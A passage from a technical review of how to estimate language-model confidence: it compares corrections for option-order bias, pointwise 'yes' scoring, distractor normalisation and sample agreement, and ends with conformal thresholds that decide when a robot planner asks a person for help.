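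When a provider returns only text, Wei and colleagues suggest keeping the answer from the original order unless it is the letter the model is biased towards. In that case, they use the answer from another order. When the other order was the original reversed, this method lowered accuracy on WinoGrande for all six of their models, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. It also does not produce a confidence estimate.

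### Fewer flips or a weaker preference

Ok and colleagues compared these corrections on the same stored letter probabilities, using benchmarks with at least three options per question. The accuracy range in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy when every right answer is at the letter where accuracy is highest and accuracy when every right answer is at the letter where it is lowest. An answer is consistently wrong if the model gives the same wrong option under every rotation.

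| Correction | Accuracy range | Questions that stopped flipping | Questions that started flipping | Change in accuracy | Change in consistently wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | – | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration variant | 8.2 | 2.6% | 1.3% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
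| Batch variant, then reversal product | 4.6 | 16.9% | 0.9% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

PriDe and the reversal product narrow the accuracy range by similar amounts, but only the product makes answers much steadier. PriDe mainly spreads the unstable answers more evenly across the letters. On questions whose answers had flipped before the correction, the share of answers at the letter the model chose most often dropped from 34.9% to 22.8%, but most of these answers still changed with the option order.

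PriDe and the product have similar accuracy ranges, but for a user who asks each question once, PriDe leaves the chance that another order would have produced a different answer nearly unchanged. PriDe needs only slightly more than one call per question, whereas the product needs two.

The batch variant did slightly better than PriDe, even though it should understate the preference on hard questions. PriDe may have done worse because logarithms magnify differences between tiny probabilities, which makes its estimate more sensitive to letters to which the model assigns almost no probability.

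The reversal product also made some answers consistently wrong, so greater consistency is poor evidence of greater accuracy. Of the questions whose answers stopped changing with option order, 39% settled on a wrong option. Most of the rest settled on the right one, but accuracy rose by only 2.8 points because the model had already answered those questions correctly under some orders.

In nine out of ten of these errors, the model had already chosen the wrong option more often than any other across the orders, so averaging was not usually the cause. The original probabilities also indicated more doubt on these questions, with the two leading options closer together than on questions that settled on the right answer, and much closer than on questions that had been consistently wrong from the start. A geometric mean preserves more of that doubt than the unrooted product, which raises confidence.

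### Preferences that reversal cannot cancel

With two options, an order and its reverse are all the orders there are, so any fixed letter preference cancels. With four, reversal only exchanges A with D and B with C. If $b_i$ is the amount the model adds to the log score of whatever is at the $i$-th of $K$ letters, the average over the two orders leaves

$$\frac{b_i + b_{K+1-i}}{2}$$

The table shows four examples.

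| Preference | Amounts added at A, B, C, D | Left after reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C over B and D | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and D over B and C | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| A over all the others | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Averaging over the original and reversed orders leaves a preference for the two outer letters unchanged, because an option at A moves to D and benefits both times. It turns a preference for A alone into a weaker preference for both outer letters. Averaging over the four rotations cancels both preferences, because each option gets every letter exactly once.

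Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding preferences of known shape to the scores models had given on MMLU. The front-to-back and alternating preferences changed none of the reversal product's answers, but the outer-letter preference remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed every added preference. On four-option questions, the part of the models' own preferences that reversal leaves behind had, on average, about half the standard deviation of the whole.

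This helps explain why combining the two methods works better than using either alone. PriDe removes most of the shared preference, including the part that remains after reversing the options, and the second order reduces flips that correcting for a shared prior cannot fix. A designer who can make two calls per question should use both methods. If four calls are available, the rotations cancel every fixed letter preference without a separate estimate.

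### Whether the confidence improves

The comparisons so far concern which answer the model gives. The effect of correction on confidence is less certain, because a correction can improve ranking without improving calibration, or the reverse.

A letter preference damages ranking only when it changes which questions get the highest confidence. Suppose the content of two questions, each with two options, supports answers at 80% and 70%. If the first answer is option B and the second is option A, a preference that doubles the odds of A changes these confidences to 67% and 82%. This reverses the ranking, and either correction would repair it. If both answers are option A, the confidences become 89% and 82%. Both are too high but correctly ranked, so correcting for order would improve only the calibration.

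In the only direct test on answer lists sampled from a model, Ren and colleagues averaged PaLM-2's scores over all orders of its answers, up to 24 per question, and found no improvement in ranking. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Task | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, all orders | Calibration-AUC, one order | Calibration-AUC, all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.26 | 58.87 | 53.17 | 52.13 |
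| TL;DR summaries | 70.20 | 70.70 | 46.65 | 43.94 |

With averaging, the model chose slightly better answers, but its scores ranked questions slightly worse. With 817 questions and 1,000 summaries, each Calibration-AUC has a standard error of about two points, so the declines may be due to chance. The letter score was also already close to chance, so there was little ranking information to recover. Order averaging doesn't correct for probability dispersion or lists with no right answer, which probably did more harm here. Ren and colleagues judged the extra calls not worthwhile and used a single order in their other experiments.

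*Bits or permutations?* reports more favorable calibration results, though on benchmark questions with one right answer each. The table compares a single option order with the arithmetic mean of four rotations. The compressed models store each weight in 4 bits.

| Model | ECE, one order | ECE, four orders | Calibration-AUC, one order | Calibration-AUC, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, uncompressed | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.687 | 0.721 |
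| Qwen3-0.6B, compressed | 0.332 | 0.087 | 0.560 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, uncompressed | 0.240 | 0.084 | 0.777 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, compressed | 0.284 | 0.086 | 0.750 | 0.782 |

Calibration improved greatly in all four cases. The compressed 0.6B model was an extreme case, answering A 78% of the time under single orders. Asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, it chose A under all four rotations, so it was right only when A was "flashlights and extra batteries". Averaging over the four orders gave that option the highest probability, 0.38, against 0.24 for the next. This made the answer correct, with confidence low enough that a cautious system would still abstain.

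Averaging probabilities across option orders improves calibration partly by lowering confidence. The highest averaged probability cannot exceed the average of the highest probabilities under each order, and it falls below that average whenever the orders favour different options. In the uncompressed 1.7B model, average confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.80 while accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.71, so lower confidence accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing of the gap between them. Temperature scaling might have achieved much of this improvement with one call per question, but it needs labelled cases to choose the temperature.

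Averaging can also lower confidence too much. In the compressed 0.6B model, confidence fell from 0.68 to 0.39 while accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.48, so the model went from 33 points overconfident to 9 points underconfident. Averaging could increase the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model that is already well calibrated.

The improvement in ranking is harder to explain by lower confidence alone, and suggests that disagreement between orders helps identify wrong answers. As further evidence, the share of the four orders that agreed with the final answer had Calibration-AUCs of 0.705 and 0.795 in the uncompressed models, nearly as good as the averaged probability. A system can compute this share even when the provider hides the probabilities.

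For assistants that put nearly all their probability on one letter, an option's average probability over four orders is roughly the fraction of orders in which the assistant picks it. An option that the assistant picks in three of the four orders gets about 0.75. This scale is coarse, but it is more useful than a confidence of 0.99 under every order.

### Changing the model itself

Training could in principle remove order effects without extra calls. Guda and colleagues add an adapter, a small set of new weights, and train only those weights while leaving the original model unchanged. The training needs no right answers. It penalises differences in an option's log-probability between orders:

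$$\text{Loss} = \sum_{r}\sum_{i}\left(\log p_r(o_i) - \log \bar{p}(o_i)\right)^2 + \lambda H$$

Here $\bar{p}(o_i)$ is the average probability of option $o_i$ over the orders, and $H$ is the entropy of the option probabilities. Without the entropy term, the model could get a perfect score by giving every option the same probability under every order.

That term rewards the model for concentrating probability on one option, whether or not the option is right. An adapter could therefore make a model more consistent across option orders but also more overconfident, which is a concern for anyone who wants to use the probabilities as confidences.

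Guda and colleagues measured how much each option's probability varied with the order of the options. This is closer to measuring confidence than counting answer flips is, but it does not show whether the models are calibrated. They tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on four datasets. On average, the adapter reduced this variance by 59% and disagreement between an order and its reverse by 53%. An adapter trained on one dataset also reduced the variance on the others by 32–86%.

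The gains were much smaller for Phi-2, one of the three models. On the three datasets about telecommunications, medicine and school science, the adapter reduced the variance by 16–20%, while the reversal product reduced it by 30–35%. For some models, a second call may therefore help more than training.

PriDe raised the variance by 188% on average in this comparison. This is hard to reconcile with Ok and colleagues' finding that PriDe leaves flips about as common as before. But variance also depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, so it can rise when a correction sharpens them, even if the answers do not change more often. Still, a designer who uses PriDe to estimate confidence should check how much the corrected probabilities change across a few option orders.

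Another approach uses reinforcement learning. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose a version of GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt, that accounts for the different orders of the options. A model trained with any of these methods to give consistent probabilities across orders can still be miscalibrated, so its calibration needs to be tested separately.

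Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead prune the output-layer weights that contribute most to the letter preference. They also propose adding an auxiliary option. In Guda and colleagues' tests, pruning reduced the variance of the option probabilities by an average of 12%, but increased it by 3–28% in Phi-2 on the three datasets above. These tests also measured how much the probabilities varied, not how well calibrated they were.

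Set-Based Prompting (McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) prevents order effects instead of correcting for them. It changes how the model encodes positions and which tokens can attend to which others, so that the order of the options cannot affect the output. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) reports that the method's effect on accuracy was usually no larger than the effect of reordering an ordinary prompt. The method requires access to the model's internals. Letter probabilities could also still reflect a preference for particular letters, because "A. Canberra" and "B. Canberra" remain different inputs even when their positions no longer matter.

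### Steadier answers without better ones

Hanna and Feng tested whether strategies that reduce order effects also raise accuracy, and found no consistent connection. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions from MMLU and ARC. They measured accuracy and answer stability, but not calibration.

In one strategy, the model answered the question without seeing the options, and a second call matched its answer to one of them. With GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this reduced the flip rate from 20.3% to 12.6% and left accuracy almost unchanged. With Llama on ARC, it raised the flip rate from 30.0% to 36.3% and lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 70.0%.

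No flips occurred when a program replaced the second call and matched the free answers to the listed ones by wording and meaning, because the program ignored the order of the list. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on MMLU fell from 81.8% to 46.7%, because the free answers were often too different from the listed ones for the program to match them correctly.

A majority vote over all rotations was safer but required four times as many calls for little gain. The table shows MMLU accuracy, in per cent, for this vote and for a single call in which the model reasoned before answering.

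| Model | Direct answer | Vote over rotations | One call with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 82.1 | 89.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 61.9 | 65.6 |

For these models, one call with reasoning was at least as accurate as four calls without it, though reasoning also uses more tokens. With reasoning, the flip rate fell by 7.2 points for GPT-4.1 mini but hardly changed for Llama, so reasoning was not a reliable way to correct for order effects.

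Hanna and Feng also removed the letters and the list. They showed the model one option at a time, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and chose the option with the highest score. This rules out order effects because the model never sees two options together. Accuracy rose in only three of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, it rose by 0.7 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell by 3.2 for Llama and 6.8 for Qwen.

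## Confidence estimates that do not depend on a list

Hanna and Feng's last strategy, scoring each option alone, removes more than order effects. If the model never sees the other candidates, a good rival cannot take probability from an answer, and bad rivals cannot inflate its share. The simplest method of this kind is pointwise evaluation. It shows the model a question $x$ with one proposed answer $y$, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of "yes" as the confidence:

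$$c(x, y) = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{yes} \mid x, y) + p(\text{no} \mid x, y)}$$

"Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" can now both get 0.9, and four wrong cities can all get 0.1.

### Asking about one answer

Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(True). When people had written the answers, their largest base model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model was worse at judging its own samples, and without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved ranking. Models of every size were better at classifying samples from smaller models.

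Ren and colleagues tested pointwise evaluation as "Sample and Eval" and also combined it with letter choice. Their hybrid has four steps:

1. Sample several answers, letter them, and add "none of the above".
2. Ask the model to choose, and select the sampled answer with the highest letter probability.
3. Discard that letter probability and ask separately whether the selected answer is correct.
4. Use the probability of "yes" as the confidence, with the option of subtracting the probability of "none of the above".

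The list is used only to compare answers to the same question, and the separate score is used to compare answers to different ones. The table gives each method's Calibration-AUC as a percentage.

| Score | PaLM-2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter choice | 53.17 | 47.97 | 46.65 |
| Pointwise | 73.79 | 48.47 | 52.34 |
| Pointwise, other candidates shown | 68.78 | 51.36 | 55.19 |
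| Hybrid | 73.76 | 51.66 | 52.19 |
| Hybrid with "none of the above" penalty | 75.34 | – | 52.05 |

For PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, the gain came from asking about one answer at a time, since choosing by letter first made no difference to the ranking. The penalty added another 1.6 points, which could be chance with 817 questions. Subtracting the penalty also makes the score depend on the list again, and the score can be negative, so it is no longer a probability.

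The large gain did not extend to GPT-3 or to the summaries, where every method stayed near chance. The GPT-3 results are the best evidence for choosing by letter, with an accuracy of 72.24% compared with 67.83% for pointwise scores. On the same questions, PaLM-2 was slightly more accurate with pointwise scores (59.12%) than when choosing by letter (58.26%).

Showing the other candidates during pointwise evaluation lowered PaLM-2's ranking on TruthfulQA but raised it slightly in the other two comparisons. Kadavath and colleagues found that showing a model five of its own sampled answers helped considerably on short answers and less on code and worked mathematics. The model can use the samples to see how often it gives each answer, which is useful evidence, but its confidence estimate then depends on a list again.

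Results in newer models are mixed. Müller and colleagues found that many models gave their long scientific answers a P(True) near 1.0, with no meaningful relation to accuracy. They attribute this to the polarisation that also affects letter probabilities, because P(True) comes from a single token too. But on short trivia questions, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reports a Calibration-AUC between 0.70 and 0.83 for four small open models. Task difficulty and the choice of metric probably each explain part of the gap. Müller and colleagues' correlation compares groups of answers with similar confidence, so if right answers score 0.999 and wrong ones 0.990, they fall in the same group and the correlation does not capture the difference between them.

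Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the calibration of both scores on MMLU for the same six post-trained models. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.22 for letter probabilities and 0.29 for P(True), and P(True) was worse in five of the six models. But the test favours letter probabilities because it scored all four options of each question. Letter probabilities add up to about 1 across the options, so they average about 25%, which is exactly the share of options that were right. P(True) scores don't have to add up to 1. Letter probabilities would lose this advantage on a sampled list, where the number of right answers is unknown.

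### The order of "yes" and "no"

Pointwise evaluation usually still includes a multiple-choice question. Kadavath and colleagues' prompt ends with "(A) True (B) False", and Ren and colleagues' prompt ends with "A) Yes B) No". The options are always in that order, so a preference for one letter can distort this score too.

A preference for option A does less harm in a yes/no question than on a list of candidates. "Yes" is at A for every answer, so a constant preference raises all the scores without changing their order. This damages calibration but does not change the Calibration-AUC.

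No published test appears to swap the two options while a language model judges its own factual answers. The closest is *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), which tested three image-processing models on 1,218 true-or-false statements about where objects are in a picture. LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose A for 79% of statements in one order and 85% in the other, so it gave the same true-or-false answer in both orders for only 36% of them. LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured the word "true", choosing it for 74% of statements when it came first and 98.5% when it came second, although only about half the statements were true. Idefics2-8B gave the same answer in both orders 93% of the time. Averaging over the two orders would cancel a fixed preference for A but not one for "true".

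Commercial models also differ in how sensitive they are to option order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the order of "yes" and "no" mostly had small effects, but it shifted GPT-5 mini's answers by up to 23.3 percentage points towards the option listed last.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated three preferences that a yes-or-no question mixes together: for an option's position, for a word, and for an affirmative verdict whatever its label. The study gave moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 1.35 million times in all, and measured each preference on a scale from −1 to 1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a preference of 0.70 for the word "no" and 0.21 for the second position. GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no preference for either word, but with neutral labels such as A and B it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative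 verdict.

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so these effect sizes may not carry over to factual questions. If they did, a tendency to affirm would raise the confidence in Sydney as well as in Canberra, and swapping the letters would not reveal it. Also asking whether the answer is wrong should help, because the same tendency then counts against the answer.

No single correction for yes/no bias will suit every model. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models lean towards answering "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) asks for "Yes" or "No" without letters, which removes any preference for a letter but not any preference for one of the words.

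### Scoring the rivals separately

When a model scores competing answers separately, its confidence in them can add up to more than 100%. A model that has little information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* calls this suggestibility, meaning that presenting a claim raises the model's confidence in it, especially when the model has little other information. The paper's method, DINCo, uses the excess over 100% as a warning that the model's confidence may be inflated.

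The model first generates rivals to its answer, called distractors, and scores each one in a separate prompt. If $c(y_0)$ is the pointwise confidence in the main answer and $D$ is the set of distractors, the normalised confidence is

$$c_{\text{norm}}(y_0) = \frac{c(y_0)}{\max\left(1,\; c(y_0) + \sum_{y \in D} w(y)\, c(y)\right)}$$

The weight $w(y)$ comes from a small separate model that classifies whether two statements contradict or imply each other. A distractor gets a lower weight if it repeats another distractor or does not contradict the main answer, so "the city of Canberra" barely lowers the confidence in "Canberra".

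Suppose Canberra scores 0.9, Sydney 0.6 and Melbourne 0.3. The total is 1.8, so dividing by it lowers the confidence in Canberra to 0.5. If four wrong cities score 0.1 each, the total is 0.4. The scores are then divided by 1, the larger of 0.4 and 1, so each stays at 0.1.

Rescaling confidences across a single list hides both the model's doubts about all the answers and its willingness to accept several incompatible ones. Asking the model to state all its confidences in one prompt has a similar weakness, because it can use simple arithmetic to make the numbers add up. In a test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, where each answer was scored separately, the total confidence across answers was higher on average when the model's answer was wrong.

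DINCo then takes the plain average of the normalised confidence and the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. These two signals often differ. On only 592 of the 1,000 questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it scored highest when judging. The table compares the methods on TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: Calibration-AUC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: Calibration-AUC |
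|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Pointwise, normalised | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCo | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCo without token probabilities | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 |

DINCo was the best calibrated method in both tests. On SimpleQA, plain sequence likelihood ranked GPT-4.1's answers slightly better (0.800), but sequence likelihood works only because the answers are short and have few natural phrasings. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, normalisation alone gave a lower ECE than the full DINCo method (0.084 against 0.177).

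Without the weights, normalisation worsened Qwen3-8B's calibration, raising its ECE from 0.240 to 0.358, because duplicates of a right answer lowered the confidence assigned to it. Even with the weights, confidence could be too low when a question has several right answers. If ibuprofen and acetaminophen both score 0.95 as headache drugs and the small model classifies them as contradictory, each falls to 0.5, which is another case of probability dispersion. Confidence in a wrong answer can also stay too high if the model fails to generate a plausible rival.

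### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Agreement among samples can also serve as a confidence estimate by itself. The system groups equivalent samples, returns the answer of the largest group, and uses that group's share of all samples as the confidence.

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from each of five commercial models and used GPT-5.4 to group them. They point out that the usual calculation is biased. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the larger group in ten samples will average 62%, not 50%, because chance favours one of them. With 50 samples, the average is still about 56%. To correct this, they choose the answer using half the samples and measure its share in the other half.

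The next table compares the held-out share with the models' stated confidence on SimpleQA and on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: ECE, stated | SimpleQA: ECE, held-out share | HLE: accuracy | HLE: ECE, stated | HLE: ECE, held-out share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.440 |
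| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 | 15.1% | 0.792 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 | 6.9% | 0.732 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 | 5.3% | 0.814 | 0.675 |

Across three benchmarks, including PopQA, the held-out share had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 of 15 comparisons, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. Holding out samples always reduced the error, but never by more than about 0.02. Part of the held-out share's advantage over stated confidence may come from the scoring, which counted replies without a readable confidence as 100% confident.

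An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17 to 0.68 is still poor. The models often repeat the same wrong answer, and drawing more samples only measures that agreement more precisely. On SimpleQA, the largest group of matching answers to a question contained 84% of Claude's answers on average, but Claude was right on 48% of the questions.

Müller and colleagues had judged agreement much more favourably, using ten samples per prompt and long scientific answers. They write that shared errors across samples, ambiguous questions and mistakes in grouping would undermine the method, but they found no systematic sign of these in their own tasks. Shared errors seem common on SimpleQA and HLE, which contain questions chosen to be hard for models. Müller and colleagues' multiple-choice tests also included many options that were easy to reject, and their arithmetic tasks needed only a comparison of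 final numbers.

Agreement among sampled answers can be useful for ranking even when its ECE is high. In the DINCo experiments, agreement among GPT-4.1's answers had a Calibration-AUC of 0.750 on SimpleQA despite an ECE of 0.220, so recalibration on labelled cases could correct much of the overconfidence. Recalibration could not separate right answers from wrong ones that the model repeats just as consistently. On Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of samples from ten to a hundred barely helped, and DINCo still performed better with a fraction of the compute.

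### From multiple choice to open answers

Good calibration on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open ones. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) asked Llama and Mistral models MMLU questions with and without the options. With options, the letter probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers better as the models became more accurate. Without options, length-normalised likelihood generally did not predict correctness in either strong or weak models. Because the confidence score changed along with the format, this comparison doesn't show that the models had less information about their own errors on open questions. But pointwise evaluation of the open answers also did poorly. Its expected calibration error did not fall as models became more accurate, and its ranking of answers improved only slightly.

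Kapoor and colleagues trained models to predict whether an answer was right, using about 20,000 graded answers, though 1,000 worked nearly as well. Estimators trained on one question format often beat an untrained estimator on the other format, but going from multiple choice to open answers was harder than the reverse. A small classifier that used the model's internal states did not make that transfer well. Adjusting the model's own weights worked much better, and even outperformed a small classifier trained on open answers.

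One reason for the partial transfer may be that these estimators learn which questions are hard. When the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong options but kept the original grades, the estimator still did about as well as the small classifier. It could only have learned from the questions, and a hard question is hard in either format.

In Chhikara's study, GPT-4o was well calibrated only when it had a list of options to choose from. *CritiCal* (2025) asked five models either how confident they were in their answer or how uncertain they were about the question. Confidence in the answer was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while uncertainty about the question was better calibrated on open-ended questions. A prompt chosen using multiple-choice tests may therefore be the wrong one for open-ended questions.

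The most direct test would compare a current model's letter probabilities on lists written by people with those on lists of its own samples, but nobody seems to have run it. Until someone does, a designer checking a system's calibration needs graded open answers from that system.

### Costs, access and remaining distortions

The table compares the methods for one open question. The costs for letter choice and the hybrid assume four sampled answers.

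| Method | Cost | Access needed | Effect of candidates | Effect of wording | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter choice | 4 answers and 1 short call | Letter probabilities | Every option can change the score | Options and question | All options |
| Pointwise | 1 answer and 1 short call | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | None on the score | Answer and question | "Yes" and "no" only |
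| Hybrid | 4 answers and 2 short calls | Both kinds of probability | On the choice; on the score only with the penalty | Answer and question | On the choice; "yes" and "no" in the score |
| DINCo | 5 samples, 5 distractors and a short call for each claim | Token probabilities, or text alone with weaker ranking | Missing rivals raise the score | Shared effects partly cancel | Shared yes-or-no effects partly cancel |
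| Grouping by meaning | 10 to 50 answers, plus grouping | Text alone | Several right answers split the share | Mainly the question | None |

Short calls take little computation because the model generates a single token, whereas an extra sample of a long scientific answer can take thousands. DINCo used 32% more computation than ten samples on trivia questions, and a version that generates and scores distractors in one step used 10% more.

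None of the methods removes the effect of the question's wording. Grouping removes most of the effect of the answer's wording, provided that the judge recognises equivalent answers. Pointwise evaluation has no such step, so a fuller or more assured answer may get a higher score. An answer may also score higher if the prompt attributes it to the model itself. Ren and colleagues ask the model whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so "no" could be the correct response to a true but unhelpful answer.

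DINCo's cancellation is exact only if suggestibility multiplies the confidence in every rival by the same factor, but a letter preference multiplies the odds. If the true confidences are 80% and 20%, doubling the odds of "yes" turns them into 89% and 33%. Normalisation then returns 73% and 27%, which add up to 100% but understate the difference between the two answers.

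## Using these confidences to decide when to act, abstain or ask

A system that reads a confidence has to turn it into a decision to act on the answer, withhold it or ask a person. Suppose a wrong action costs $L$ and a question to a person costs $k$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, so acting is cheaper than asking when

$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

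If an error is ten times as bad as asking a question, the system should act when its answer is more than 90% likely to be correct. Stated confidences can be used with this rule only if they match actual accuracy. If answers with a stated confidence of 92% are right only 70% of the time, acting on them is, on average, as bad as asking three questions.

A designer with labelled past cases doesn't need calibrated probabilities and can choose the threshold that gives the lowest loss on those cases. This works if the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, even if it is miscalibrated. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) tested such thresholds with a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and either −1 or −2 for a wrong answer. The best thresholds for these two penalties would be 1/2 and 2/3 if the models' probabilities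 were calibrated, but they weren't, so the researchers fitted the thresholds on training questions. Every model then scored at least as well as it had without abstaining, and the gains were larger under the heavier penalty. Some of the gain was easy to get, since a model with a negative score can reach zero by never answering.

Both approaches also need a confidence that stays the same under irrelevant changes, such as swapping two options.

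### A robot that asks for help

KnowNo, a robot planner that Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), uses letter probabilities to decide when to ask. (This is the robotics group whose work shortly preceded the PaLM-2 tests on TruthfulQA, which a different Ren led.) Someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The planner then takes four steps:

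1. A language model, usually PaLM-2 Large, reads a description of the scene and proposes four different actions.
2. A program adds "an option not listed here", shuffles the five options and gives them letters.
3. The model's letter probabilities serve as scores, and the program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

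With the added option, the list contains a right answer even when all four proposals are wrong. In that case, the person tells the robot what to do.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction. The researchers collect $N$ past cases, label the right option in each, and compute how poorly the model scored it, $\kappa_i = 1 - p_i(\text{right option})$. For a tolerated error rate $\epsilon$, they set

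$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } \kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_N$$

and keep the options

$$C(x) = \{\, y : p(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat{q} \,\}$$

The guarantee is that the right option of a new case is in this set with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$.

With 19 past cases and an error rate of 10%, $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so $\hat{q}$ is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the program keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee holds because the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It falls at or below the 18th smallest old score with probability 18/20. This is true even if the letter probabilities are poorly calibrated or biased toward particular letters.

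The decision in a particular case can still depend on option order. In the earlier example, where the letter A doubles an option's odds, the two options get 75% and 25% in one order, so only one reaches the 0.3 threshold and the robot acts. In the other order they get 43% and 57%, so both stay in the set and the robot asks.

The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. With only 19 cases, there is about an 8% chance of drawing a set whose threshold covers the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, to be 99% sure of meeting the target with the set they had. For a target error rate of 15%, this means calibrating to about 11%. Labelling 400 cases took them an hour and a half for single actions and about four hours for tasks with several steps.

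In those longer tasks, the score for a sequence is the lowest probability given to any of its correct steps, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence. When a robot arm sorted three toy foods by a person's tastes, it planned 76% of the trials correctly, against a target of 75%. It asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials. Without help, 41% of the plans were correct.

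### What a biased score costs

Since the guarantee holds for any score, a poor score makes the robot ask for help more often rather than fail more often. Ren, Dixit and colleagues showed this in a simulation by replacing the letter probabilities with the likelihood of each option's full text. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which the robot asked for help, all at a 15% error rate.

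| What the instruction left unclear | Letter probability | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object, as in "receptacle" for a bowl | 18 | 32 | 36 |
| The direction, as in "next to" | 69 | 82 | 88 |
| The number, as in "a few blocks" | 79 | 100 | 100 |

The likelihoods did worst on the third kind of instruction, where the options varied most in length. On these instructions the robot asked every time, which meets any success target but makes the planner pointless.

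A letter preference has a similar drawback. Suppose every case has two options, and the model would give the right one 60% based on content alone. Without a letter preference, the threshold would be 0.6, only the right option would reach it, and the robot would never ask. If the letter A doubles an option's odds and the program shuffles the options, the right option gets 75% in half the cases and 43% in the other half. The threshold has to fall to 0.43 for the right option to reach it in the second half. The wrong option gets 57% in those cases and also reaches the threshold, so the robot asks in half of all cases without becoming more accurate.

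The closest real test used a robot in an office kitchen, with a success target of 85%. PaLM-2 Large ran on the robot, but the researchers evaluated only the plans of the other two models in the table.

| Model | Plans that succeeded | Average number of options kept | Instructions on which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 Large | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2 Large, instruction-tuned | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
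| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |

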